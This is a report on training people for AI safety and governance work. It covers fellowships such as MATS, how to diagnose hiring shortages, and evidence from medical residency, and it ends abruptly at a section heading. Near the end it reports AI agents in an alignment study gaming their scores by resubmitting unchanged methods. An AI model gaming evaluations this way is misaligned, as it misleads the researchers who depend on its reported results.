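# Training people for AI safety and governance: what the evidence on workforce development shows

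## The programmes, the roles and what lasting capability means

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether because a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. The field is young and has no standard qualification. Many of the people who work in it entered through short programmes: an online course of a week or two, a research project alongside a degree or a job, or a fellowship, which is a paid placement for learning and producing work that usually lasts three months to two years. Nonprofit organisations run most of these programmes, and a few AI companies run their own. It is fairly easy to find out whether alumni got jobs but much harder to establish whether they can still do good work five years later, and on that point AI safety has far less evidence than medicine has about the training of doctors.

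### The work people train for

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. In a career roadmap posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, Mikhail divides the research into empirical work, mostly experiments on transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models), and theoretical work, essentially mathematics. Mikhail guesses that more than 80% of full-time researchers do empirical work. Engineers build the software for these experiments, but the two jobs overlap because empirical researchers also need considerable engineering skill. AI security protects models and the computers that hold them from theft and tampering, and it draws more on ordinary information security than on machine learning.

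AI governance is research, policy and regulatory work on how AI is developed and used. Some of it happens in think tanks and companies, and some in government, where a person trained only in AI may spend much of their time on other subjects. TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress, lists its 2026 placements in *Where They're Serving*. One fellow, on the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, handles AI, intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance. Another, in one representative's office, covers space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services and education.

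Generalists work mainly outside research, in operations, programme management or field-building (recruiting and connecting people for the field). Research managers have a similar role, helping researchers plan, finish and communicate work without setting its scientific direction. Programmes for generalists are scarce and recent. MATS (2026), a full-time research fellowship in Berkeley and London that has run since late 2021, did not open a track for founders and field-builders until its autumn 2026 cohort.

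### Three forms of training

Programme names are a poor guide to what happens in them. "Fellowship", for example, can mean a summer of research or two years in a congressional office. It is more useful to ask who corrects the trainee's work, how often and for how long, and who is accountable if the work is wrong.

Mentorship is regular guidance of one trainee by a more experienced person, who need not employ the trainee. In a cohort programme a group starts together and follows a shared schedule. Apprenticeship is paid work under supervision in which responsibility grows as the trainee shows competence. In their pure forms they differ like this:

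| | Mentorship | Cohort programme | Apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who corrects the work | One experienced person | Teachers and fellow trainees | A supervisor at the workplace |
| How often | At regular meetings, often weekly | When the schedule calls for it | In the course of daily work |
| For how long | While the pair keeps meeting | Until the course ends | Usually a year or more |
| Who carries responsibility | The trainee | The trainee, though little outside the course depends on it | The employer, who hands over more with time |

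Hardly any real programme uses only one form of training. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for the January 2027 cohort, fellows can expect at least one hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who can help when a project stalls. Alongside this mentorship, fellows start together, share an office, meals and housing, and complete two common milestones, which MATS described to applicants in January 2026 as a research plan and a poster presentation. About three quarters then continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which requires their mentor's endorsement and a favourable blind review of their earlier work. During the extension, MATS still provides funding and office space, but fellows are responsible for their own progress. They take on more responsibility, as apprentices do, but without an employer who is accountable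 for the result.

A fellow who works 40 hours a week for twelve weeks works 480 hours in total and is guaranteed 12 hours with the mentor. Many mentors surely give more. Still, a programme designer who wants to know how much correction a fellow receives should count the hours with the mentor rather than the length of the programme.

Employers combine these forms of training differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers established technical leaders a paid residency of six weeks to six months (Anthropic, 2026). Its researchers outline the problems and each resident has a staff mentor, so the residency resembles a very short apprenticeship, with time set aside for self-study. In an embedded placement, a fellow works in a government office, legislature or think tank but is funded by a separate organisation. Horizon, for example, trains experts in emerging technology, helps them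 find a host in US policy and funds one or two years of full-time work there (Horizon, 2026). The host presumably corrects the fellow's work day to day, because its own work could suffer if a briefing is wrong.

The word "residency" can mislead here, because in medicine it means the years of hospital work after medical school, when residents treat patients under a senior doctor who remains answerable for their care. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* announces a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months with almost the opposite approach to supervision. Residents pursue their own research agenda, with a progress review about every 12 weeks, and "Advisors are a resource, not a line of oversight." This may well suit an experienced researcher, but evidence about hospital residencies is of little use in judging it.

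### The usual route, and how many people take it

The usual technical route starts with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's *Only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well* advertises free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which participants finish in one intensive week or spread over several. Those who lack engineering skill may add ARENA, which *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes as a four- to five-week bootcamp in London. ARENA's full curriculum is free online.

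The next step is a part-time project. SPAR, a remote programme, matches beginners with researchers for three months. Participants need no previous research experience and work 5 to 20 hours a week, while mentors give 2 to 10 hours, according to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*. Full-time fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs follow. LASR Labs is a 13-week programme in London where small teams take a project through to publication. The step after a fellowship is, with luck, a first job.

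The policy route has similar stages. In 2026 Horizon also offered a nine-month virtual "Career Accelerator", with an individual mentor and group training, for people testing whether policy suits them. Full-time options include GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, a three-month programme in Washington at a research centre for AI governance, with a $21,000 stipend. An embedded placement of a year or two may follow. This is already a full-time policy post, so it is hard to say where training ends and the first job begins.

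Each stage is narrower than the one before. Mikhail estimates a roughly 20% chance of a place at SPAR in autumn 2025 for someone who applied to several projects, and a roughly 5% acceptance rate at MATS for summer 2026. The same happens within a single organisation. Apart Research's *About* reports more than 8,700 participants in its weekend research sprints and a little over 100 researchers in its fellowship.

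Not everyone moves through the programmes in order. In a hand count of over 600 current participants and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships, only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand. Some may have taken a short course that their profiles did not mention, but many evidently came from a doctorate or a job instead.

The training programmes have grown quickly. BlueDot Impact's *About us* records 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, reported 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, and SPAR listed more than 130 projects the following spring. MATS takes around 120 fellows per cohort and increased from two cohorts a year to three in 2026.

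An estimate from April 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people across the field will finish technical research fellowships during 2026. There are perhaps 15 to 20 governance fellowships, which would add hundreds more people. These figures are rough because the technical estimate has no published method and anyone who finishes two fellowships in the year might be counted twice.

Even so, a single year's fellows would outnumber the people already working in technical AI safety. A 2025 count found the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in everything else. That count was surely too low, because it covered only organisations known for AI safety. A member of one research centre also objected that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. But even if the true technical figure were double, the fellows would still outnumber the existing staff. It is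 hard to see how a field of that size could hire and supervise all of them.

### What should last

Lasting capability means three things: retaining skills, staying in the work, and being able to supervise others. A programme can produce any one of these without the other two.

Skill has lasted if the person can still do the work some years later, without the programme's mentor, office and deadlines. Programmes seldom measure this. They count publications, and MATS reports more than 220 papers with over 19,000 citations. These papers contribute to research, but a paper written with a mentor during a placement shows what the two of them could do together at that time. Jobs are also an imperfect measure of skill. Mikhail says fellowships help people through skills, "career capital" (papers and lines on a résumé) and contacts, and a résumé line or a contact can win somebody a post without making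 them any better at it.

Programmes also have to consider which skills will last, because experimental tools in AI go out of date fast. Anthropic, explaining why it wants senior people from other disciplines, argues that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters. If that is right, a curriculum built around current software will soon be out of date, and a skills test at graduation will be a rather poor guide to the person's value three years later.

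Retention, the share of trainees still in the intended kind of work after a stated time, is easier to measure. Both the kind of work and the time need to be fixed in advance, because a six-month rate is not comparable to a five-year rate, and working in AI is not the same as working in AI safety. A fellow who goes on to make commercial models more powerful has left the intended work, even if their career goes well, unless the programme defined its purpose very loosely.

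Programmes most easily neglect supervision skills, because trainees don't use them until they have trainees of their own. In a field growing this fast, that happens soon. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS graduate. A person may therefore go from receiving an hour of guidance a week to giving it within a year or so, with little practice in spotting another person's errors or deciding when to let a beginner struggle. Some will supervise well, but being a strong researcher or having spent a decade in the field does not guarantee it.

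### What a programme adds

MATS reported in January 2026 that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni and 80 of them work in the field, but 60 of those 80 would have done so without the programme because they were already able, committed and well connected. The programme then added only 20 people to the field.

The 20 are its counterfactual effect, the difference between what trainees did afterwards and what they would have done without the programme. The other 60 reflect a selection effect, the part of alumni success that comes from whom the programme admitted. Selection is likely to be strong in AI safety. Mikhail's impression from anecdotes is that the median person admitted to a full-time technical fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or the equivalent.

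This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second programme admits less obvious candidates, and only 40 of its 100 alumni end up in the field, but 10 would have got there alone. It added 30 people with half the first programme's success rate. A funder who compared only the success rates would back the programme that added fewer people. The same calculation works separately for each part of lasting capability. A fellowship might change nobody's career and still make the 60 much better at their work, or bring their first useful paper forward by a year.

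However, nobody observes the 60. Asking alumni is a start, but *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, cautions that its 123 respondents were self-selected and skew towards engaged and successful alumni. It treats their views of what MATS did for them as opinions, not as a controlled estimate. Most better designs need a comparison group, which the programme has to plan for before it admits anyone.

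### Why look to medicine and security

Medicine has trained people through supervised practice for generations, on a large enough scale that researchers can compare training arrangements and follow doctors for years afterwards. Day-to-day work in cybersecurity is closer to AI safety, because techniques date quickly, attackers adapt and employers complain of staff shortages. Governments have tried both cybersecurity apprenticeships and scholarships that require graduates to work in public service for some years. Between them, the two fields have tested most of what an AI safety programme might want to do.

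Medicine and cybersecurity differ from AI safety in ways that affect which findings carry over. Doctors need a licence, which in the United States requires time in residency. Studies of residency therefore compare one kind with another, and can show little about what would happen to a doctor who had none. Nobody needs a licence to do AI safety research, so a fellowship should be judged against starting work directly. Cybersecurity is in between, with many certificates but few legal barriers to entry outside government.

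Other fields also have more settled standards of good work. A supervising surgeon knows what a sound operation looks like, and a security tester can tell whether they got into the system. AI safety researchers disagree about which lines of research reduce risk at all, so two competent mentors may give opposite advice on the same project. Findings about how often to give feedback probably apply better to AI safety than findings about what the feedback should contain.

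Medical residency is also much longer than MATS. A US residency lasts at least three years, and a resident working the permitted maximum of 80 hours a week works as many hours in six weeks as the 480-hour MATS research phase contains. An effect that appeared after years of hospital practice therefore gives no reason to expect the same effect from a summer programme.

Hospitals and government agencies tend to stay open, but most technical AI safety organisations are new. Of the 70 or so in the 2025 count, more than three quarters dated from 2021 or later. A nurse or network defender who leaves one employer can usually find another that wants the same skills, whereas an AI safety researcher whose organisation closes may find nobody else hiring for that line of research. Low retention in this field can therefore result from a lack of stable employers as much as from problems with the training.

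## Finding out which people are missing

A post can stay unfilled for six months for several reasons, though the manager will usually blame a talent shortage. There may have been no applicants, or none who could do the work. Some may have been capable, but no one on the staff had time to supervise them, or the money never arrived. Training helps directly only where applicants lack skill. Where supervisors or money are short, it increases competition for the same few jobs, so a programme needs to know which problem it faces before anyone writes a curriculum.

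### Four conditions called a shortage

Hiring records can usually tell the conditions apart:

| Condition | What the records show | What would lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Too few applicants | Few applications of any quality | Advertising, better pay, another location |
| Too few qualified applicants | Many applications but few passes on a realistic work test, with a supervisor and a budget waiting | Training, or a better test |
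| Too few supervisors | Capable finalists rejected, and offers only to people who need little guidance | Another senior colleague, or more of the present ones' time |
| Too little money or headcount | Capable finalists and a willing supervisor, but no approved post | A grant or a budget decision |

The most useful question to ask an employer is why it did not also hire the runner-up from its last hiring round. If there was no credible runner-up, the employer is short of strong applicants. If there was one, but nobody could have managed them or the budget covered only one post, better-trained applicants would not have led to another hire.

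Suppose a research group receives 300 applications and 12 people pass its work test. It has money for six posts, but its two senior researchers can each take on only one newcomer, so it hires two people. If a new fellowship doubled the number who pass to 24, the group would still hire only two.

Whether an employer considers a candidate qualified can depend on how much supervision it can offer. An employer with supervisors to spare may regard a bright graduate as qualified. If those supervisors are gone a year later, the same employer will want someone who can run a project alone, and its records will show a lack of qualified applicants even though only the supervision has changed. A programme designer can detect this by asking whether the employer would have made an offer to any rejected candidate if a senior colleague had been free to guide them for, say, five hours a week.

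The diagnosis should start with one job in one place, because London may have too many junior experimenters while Washington lacks legislative staff who understand AI. The designer then asks a dozen or so employers for last year's figures on applications, work-test passes, offers, acceptances and weeks to fill each post. After the question about runners-up, it is worth speaking separately to the person who would supervise a new hire and the person who approves the budget, since the hiring manager may not know either person's situation well.

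Finally, the designer has to ask the same questions about the time when trainees will finish. If a programme takes six months to set up and admit people, then runs for three months with an optional extension of up to a year, its first graduates will look for work 9 to 21 months after the diagnosis.

### What technical employers report

Nobody appears to have published figures of this kind for AI safety. The closest substitute is a set of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, which MATS Research held in the last quarter of 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews, and he presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

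A major constraint for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore choose people who can set their own research agenda and contribute almost at once. Rejected applicants see a very high bar, which interviewees attributed to the shortage of supervisors. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them. Training more juniors would not have removed either obstacle.

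Interviewees wanted technical staff who could do more than run experiments. They asked for people with deeper training in machine learning who could also navigate a large codebase and coordinate across teams. Most of all, they wanted research taste, the ability to spot promising directions, scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Fellowships can do little to fill jobs that involve building safety methods into commercial models. This work takes years of industry experience, outsiders cannot study it, and the leading AI companies mostly recruit for it from their existing engineers.

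Interviewees said governance mainly lacks people who combine policy knowledge with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy is made. Interviewees also wanted people who can explain technical matters to non-experts, build relationships with opponents and accept partial wins. MATS held fewer governance interviews and does not give their number, so these answers are a list of things to ask about rather than a finding about the governance job market.

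MATS runs fellowships, so it may be biased when it assigns them a "crucial role" in hiring. But an organisation that produces junior researchers has little to gain from reporting that employers cannot absorb them, which makes the point about supervisors more believable. The larger weakness in the main result is that MATS Research does not count vacancies or capable finalists who were turned away. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 edition had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly checked.

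A spring 2026 review of roughly three years of published material on hiring in AI safety also concluded that the field has a greater shortage of senior researchers than of junior ones. But that conclusion relies on the MATS interviews, so it does not independently confirm them. The reviewer, who had been in the field for four months at the time, warns that most of the material comes from a few sources, in particular MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Both fund or run the programmes whose usefulness is in question.

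The review adds two observations that are closer to hiring records. Nearly half of the AI company posts on one large careers board asked for information security skills, while very few programmes train people for AI security. This count of advertised jobs doesn't show how hard they are to fill. In governance, at least a few fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. This looks like a lack of qualified applicants, but hurried selection could produce the same pattern, and the review notes that staff at the most popular fellowships have very little time for each application. The review found almost no recent public information on what governance employers themselves need.

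### The shortage of generalists

Generalists are most often described as missing. A 2025 count found more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of which were for people outside research. Counting programmes doesn't show whether employers would hire their graduates, and the evidence on that is thin and partly contradictory.

In 2026 two generalists trying to enter the field approached about 20 organisations. They published findings from seven interviews and one written answer, mostly from governance and field-building organisations. They acknowledge that their position inclines them to see a gap.

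Their interviewees agreed that most people get generalist jobs through a personal connection. Several said open hiring rounds brought in few applications, or applications from people who did not know the field. Citing anecdotes, the spring 2026 review reports that many such openings attract hundreds of applications but almost nobody meets the standard. The disagreement matters because advertising could address a lack of applicants, but a lack of qualified ones calls for training. Both accounts may be true of different jobs, with junior posts attracting many applicants and senior ones very few.

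The interviews offer some support for that reading. Participants saw a shortage of people with years of experience in management, finance or government, but not of motivated juniors. Several thought such experienced people could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. If they are right, a generalist programme should recruit experienced managers and give them a short introduction to the field, because a year of training for recent graduates would not meet the need. However, the head of one small research organisation, who had filled the last vacancy through a referral, saw no serious problem.

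Employers also disagree about what a qualified generalist is. Some screen first for commitment to the mission, others for professional competence. For research managers, one interviewee thought a strong project manager would struggle without research knowledge, while another thought seniority mattered more. In a discussion of the 2025 count, someone with long hiring experience argued that a technical recruit can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager cannot easily learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. A programme cannot know whom to admit for a given job until employers settle what qualifies someone for it.

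### How headline gap figures are made

Cybersecurity and medicine have much larger workforces and long-running estimates of their shortages, but a training designer can't tell from the headline numbers which people are missing there either. ISC2, a membership body that certifies cybersecurity professionals, estimated in 2024 that the world had about 5.5 million people in cybersecurity and needed about 4.8 million more. This gap is the difference between the number of people available and the number organisations would need to secure themselves properly. ISC2 estimates it largely from a survey and states that it is not a count of vacancies.

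This kind of need includes positions that employers aren't paying for. If a bank needs ten analysts to be properly secure but pays for six, the other four count toward the global gap, even though graduates can't apply for those jobs. Respondents to the same 2024 survey named lack of budget as the top cause of their staff shortages, which training cannot fix. ISC2 also sells training and certification, so it has an interest in reporting a large gap.

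The Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, projected in 2024 that the United States would be short of between 13,500 and 86,000 physicians by 2036. Its model estimates supply from the number of doctors entering and leaving practice, and demand by applying people's current use of care to a larger and older population. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on the assumptions, yet news reports tend to quote the upper end. In 2014, a committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed earlier projections and found no credible evidence of a general shortage. It criticised forecasters for relying on doubtful ratios of doctors to patients and for ignoring changes in how care is delivered, such as nurses taking over some of a doctor's tasks.

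Even the number of people already in post can be hard to obtain. The US government launched a Cyber Workforce Dashboard in 2023 to help federal agencies plan their staffing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined its use at six randomly selected agencies. According to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026), five were not using it, and neither was the Office of Personnel Management, which runs it. For security reasons the dashboard shows percentages instead of headcounts, and in August 2025 it still displayed data from September 2024. The State Department could not use it for planning because it left out the Foreign Service.

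GAO tried to add up the federal cyber workforce in September 2025. Agencies reported at least 63,934 federal employees, costing $9.3 billion a year, and 4,151 contractor staff, costing $5.2 billion. That works out to about $145,000 per employee and $1.25 million per contractor, so many contractors must be missing from the count. Twenty-two of the 23 agencies had partial or no data on their contractors, and GAO called the totals "incomplete and unreliable".

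A government cannot calculate its staff shortage without knowing how many people it employs, and the size of the shortage would not reveal its cause. Officials at selected agencies told GAO that their main difficulties in managing cyber staff were recruitment, retention and inadequate funding, each of which calls for a different response. AI safety has a similar problem on a much smaller scale, because the 2025 count of about 600 technical staff was too low by an unknown amount. A dozen careful conversations about runners-up would be more useful to a programme than an estimate of the whole field's shortage.

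### Demand when the trainee finishes

The skills employers need may soon change. Organisations interviewed by MATS Research expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI agents take over coding and running experiments. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and skill in directing AI systems to matter more. Some also reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept messy code that someone else must rewrite.

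Progress at OpenAI suggests that two to five years may be too slow a forecast for some tasks. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model while it trained, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Newcomers might expect to be given the monitoring work. Writing inference code requires the familiarity with large codebases that employers told MATS they could not find, so that skill still looks worth teaching.

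Citing figures that OpenAI released earlier in the autumn, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a small part of what agents did. That could mean that agents plan badly, or just that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

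Alignment research provides a harder test of the employers' forecast. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received a score, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

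The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it somewhat. Another comparison in the same work is more relevant to training. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 more, and the human ideas brought no improvement. Employers count proposing a promising direction as taste and expect it to remain valuable, but agents seem able to do without human direction on problems with a good score to aim at.

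Research proposals have no such score, and models do worse at choosing among them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which model is best. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

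Human taste is less settled than the 77% suggests, because the benchmark keeps only pairs with a clear difference in score. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% after they talked through their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading a proposal. A fellowship could easily run a similar exercise, with trainees scoring proposals alone, discussing them in pairs and scoring them again. This would at least expose careless reading, although people who agree more are not necessarily right more often.

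*IdeaTaste* (2026), another benchmark, suggests that taste is more than one skill. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that the same research communities later published. The agents were better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Anyone running a programme that promises to teach taste should specify which of these two skills they mean.

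So the employers are probably right that junior execution work will shrink, but seniority is a poor guide to which skills will keep their value. How easily someone can check the result matters more. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, work out how a system might cause harm, interpret surprising results and notice when a good score means little. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. A technical curriculum for people who finish in 2028 should therefore spend more time on building tests and checking an agent's work, and less on fluency with current software.

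Dropping hands-on work altogether would be risky. The senior engineers who catch bad AI code learned to do so over years of writing their own, and none of these studies tests whether beginners can develop that judgement only by reviewing AI code. The studies also don't measure governance work, where much of the job is winning the trust of people who disagree.

Regulation can also create demand faster than any training programme can respond. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement falls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. A fellowship that opened today could not supply anyone by the deadline. The companies will presumably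 move existing staff or recruit experienced people, and if they recruit from nonprofits, those nonprofits will have even fewer supervisors. Junior audit jobs may follow, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, and before then anyone designing a course for AI auditors would have to guess what an audit will contain.

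## Supervised work over years: the evidence from medical residency

Once a programme has confirmed that people lack a skill, it has to choose how to teach it. Medical residency is a good place to look for evidence because hospitals record patient outcomes, and researchers can link those outcomes to where the doctor trained many years earlier.

### How responsibility passes to the resident

A new resident examines a patient and proposes a plan, which a senior doctor checks before anyone acts on it. In an operation, the senior doctor stands at the table, lets the resident do the parts they can manage, and takes over if something goes wrong. The resident gets corrections within minutes, and often again the next morning, when the patient's condition shows whether the plan worked. As the resident improves, the senior doctor supervises from elsewhere in the building, and eventually by telephone.

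For a long time this handover depended mostly on the resident's year of training and on supervisors' impressions. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed making it explicit through "entrustable professional activities". These are specific pieces of work, such as a routine caesarean, that a programme lists in advance and hands over one at a time. Supervisors watch a resident do the task several times, then decide how much supervision they still need for it. A resident may be allowed to manage a normal birth alone but still need a senior doctor in the room for a forceps delivery.

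| What the trainee may do | In a hospital | A possible equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Observes a caesarean | Follows a mentor through the design of an experiment |
| Act with a supervisor present | Operates with the senior doctor at the table | Designs an experiment while the mentor looks on |
| Act with a supervisor close by | Operates while the senior doctor is in the building | Runs the experiment alone, but the mentor checks code and data before anyone uses the result |
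| Act alone | Operates and reports afterwards | Publishes the result, or briefs an official on it, without a prior check |
| Supervise others | Oversees a junior resident's caesarean | Checks a newer fellow's experiment |

Patients seem to be safe while residents take over work from their supervisors, as long as a supervisor is present. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) covered 97 studies, 43 of which compared residents with fully trained doctors. In 31 of the 43, patients did about equally well, though in 12 of those 31 the residents took longer to operate. One study of residents working without supervision found more complications and longer hospital stays.

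The same review includes three randomised trials of feedback. In two, residents received feedback on their care of diabetic patients. The smaller trial found no difference, while the larger found better control of diabetes. In the third, residents spent 40 hours over eight months on role-play with feedback, and their patients were more satisfied than those of residents who did not take part.

Nearly all of this research concerns care during training, when a supervisor can still step in if something goes wrong. Only one of the 97 studies followed doctors into independent practice.

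### Whether better programmes produce better doctors

*Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes that study. The researchers examined 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007 and traced the 4,124 obstetricians who performed the deliveries to 107 residency programmes, 43% of those in the country. They counted major maternal complications, such as severe tears, heavy bleeding and infection, and adjusted for the mother's health and insurance, the doctor's sex and years of experience, and several other differences.

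The team ranked the programmes by their graduates' complication rates and divided them into fifths. After adjustment, 10.3% of women had a major complication if their obstetrician trained in the best fifth of programmes, compared with 13.6% for the worst fifth, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 3.8). For an obstetrician who attends 120 births a year, that amounts to about four more women with a major complication.

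Programmes whose graduates had few complications of one kind also tended to have few of the others, in both vaginal and caesarean births, so a quirk of one measure is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the gap may still be luck, because the team used the same complication rates to rank the programmes and to compare them. It also had only about 39 doctors per programme on average, so a few unusually good or bad graduates who happened to settle in Florida or New York could change a programme's rank.

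The more serious worry is that the best programmes may simply admit the most able students. To test this, the team obtained scores from medical licensing examinations, which doctors typically take near the start of residency, for 74% of the obstetricians. Adjusting for these scores hardly changed the programmes' rankings, so the scores do not explain the results.

Asch suggests that skills learned in residency may matter more to patients than whatever students bring with them, or that the examinations may fail to capture clinical ability. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because a written test can't measure steady hands or calm in an emergency, and programmes that interview applicants may pick up some of what it misses. The study makes it more likely that training matters, but it can't show how much of the 3.3 points comes from training and how much from selection. A funder deciding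 which programme to expand needs to know this, although, as Asch points out, a pregnant woman choosing a doctor does not.

### Initial skill and later experience

Alternatively, the first job may teach so much that differences between new doctors soon disappear. *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill* (Epstein, Nicholson and Asch, 2013) examined this by following 1,864 obstetricians in the same two states from their first year after residency, covering about two million births. The researchers calculated each doctor's complication rate for each year relative to that of established colleagues, adjusting for differences between patients.

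New obstetricians' complication rates fell by roughly 0.18 percentage points a year. But doctors in the best quarter in their first year still had fewer complications at least 15 years later than those who started in the worst quarter. In the study's model, moving from the worst quarter to the best lowers a doctor's complication rate by 5.4 percentage points, while going from one year of experience to 17 lowers it by 2.9.

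Epstein and colleagues measured "initial skill" after four years of residency, so it already includes whatever the residency taught and can't show that talent matters more than experience. It also includes the effect of the hospital where each doctor started. When the researchers accounted for that hospital, initial skill's share of the variation that the model could explain dropped from around 80% to between 2% and 11%, while the hospital accounted for 58% to 76%. Most of these doctors never changed hospital during the study, so good nurses and well-run wards could keep a doctor's results good for years, and that effect is hard to separate from personal skill.

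The model also explains only 4% to 9% of the total variation in doctors' annual results, partly because of chance. When a doctor handles 120 births a year and about one in eight has complications, chance alone typically shifts the doctor's annual complication rate by about three percentage points in either direction. A single year's record is therefore a poor basis for judging an individual doctor, though averages over hundreds of doctors can reveal a difference between groups.

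### How long the habits last

Complication rates measure how well doctors do their work. Residents also pick up habits about how much to do, such as when to order another scan, call in a specialist or wait. Candice Chen and colleagues studied these habits by comparing spending by doctors who had trained in regions with high and low medical spending. Their data covered 2,851 primary care doctors and nearly 492,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Higher spending doesn't reliably improve health, so the comparison is more about style of practice than quality of care.

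George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) found that doctors who trained in high-spending regions spent about $522, or 7%, more per patient after adjustment for differences in patients, doctors and communities. Among doctors within seven years of residency, the gap was $2,434, or 29%. It shrank with time in practice and was no longer significant among those 16 to 19 years out.

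Where doctors settle could explain some of this. The American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* reports that nearly 70% of doctors who trained in a high-spending region went on to practise in one. But even among doctors practising in high-spending regions, those who had trained in a high-spending region spent nearly $2,000 more per patient than those who had trained in a low-spending region.

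The fade is less certain than it looks. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, all the claims came from 2011, so Chen's team compared recent graduates with older ones instead of following the same doctors over time. The older doctors may have lost the habits of their training, or training in the early 1990s may have differed less from region to region.

Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed the same internists, who specialise in adult medicine, from a certification examination in 2002 to the one they took about ten years later to keep their certificates. The researchers picked out questions whose correct answer was the least intensive option, such as watchful waiting. For 2,714 internists who had left the region where they trained, they measured how intensively doctors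 in the new region treated patients near the end of life.

Among movers with similar scores in 2002, those in the most intensive regions scored at about the 44th percentile on these questions a decade later, compared with the 53rd for those in the least intensive regions. Among 1,146 internists who had stayed where they trained, the region's intensity made no difference to this score once the researchers adjusted for the starting score. Presumably their surroundings had already influenced them during residency and kept reinforcing that influence afterward.

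The drift is real but small. An examination contained about 16 such questions, and the gap between the two groups of movers is less than half a question. Examination answers also show what doctors know they should do, which may differ from what they do in practice. And the movers chose their destinations, so doctors already inclined towards intensive treatment may have chosen places that practised it.

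Together, the two studies suggest that habits from a residency of several years remain visible for roughly 10 to 15 years, and that a new workplace begins to change them well before then. Chen's team could measure how much of the training remained but not why it faded. Based on the findings of Weng and colleagues, the change of workplace is a likely reason. The obstetricians' lasting differences fit this explanation, because most of those doctors stayed in one hospital and had no new workplace to change their early habits. How long training lasts therefore depends partly on where doctors work next.

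### Whether fewer hours did harm

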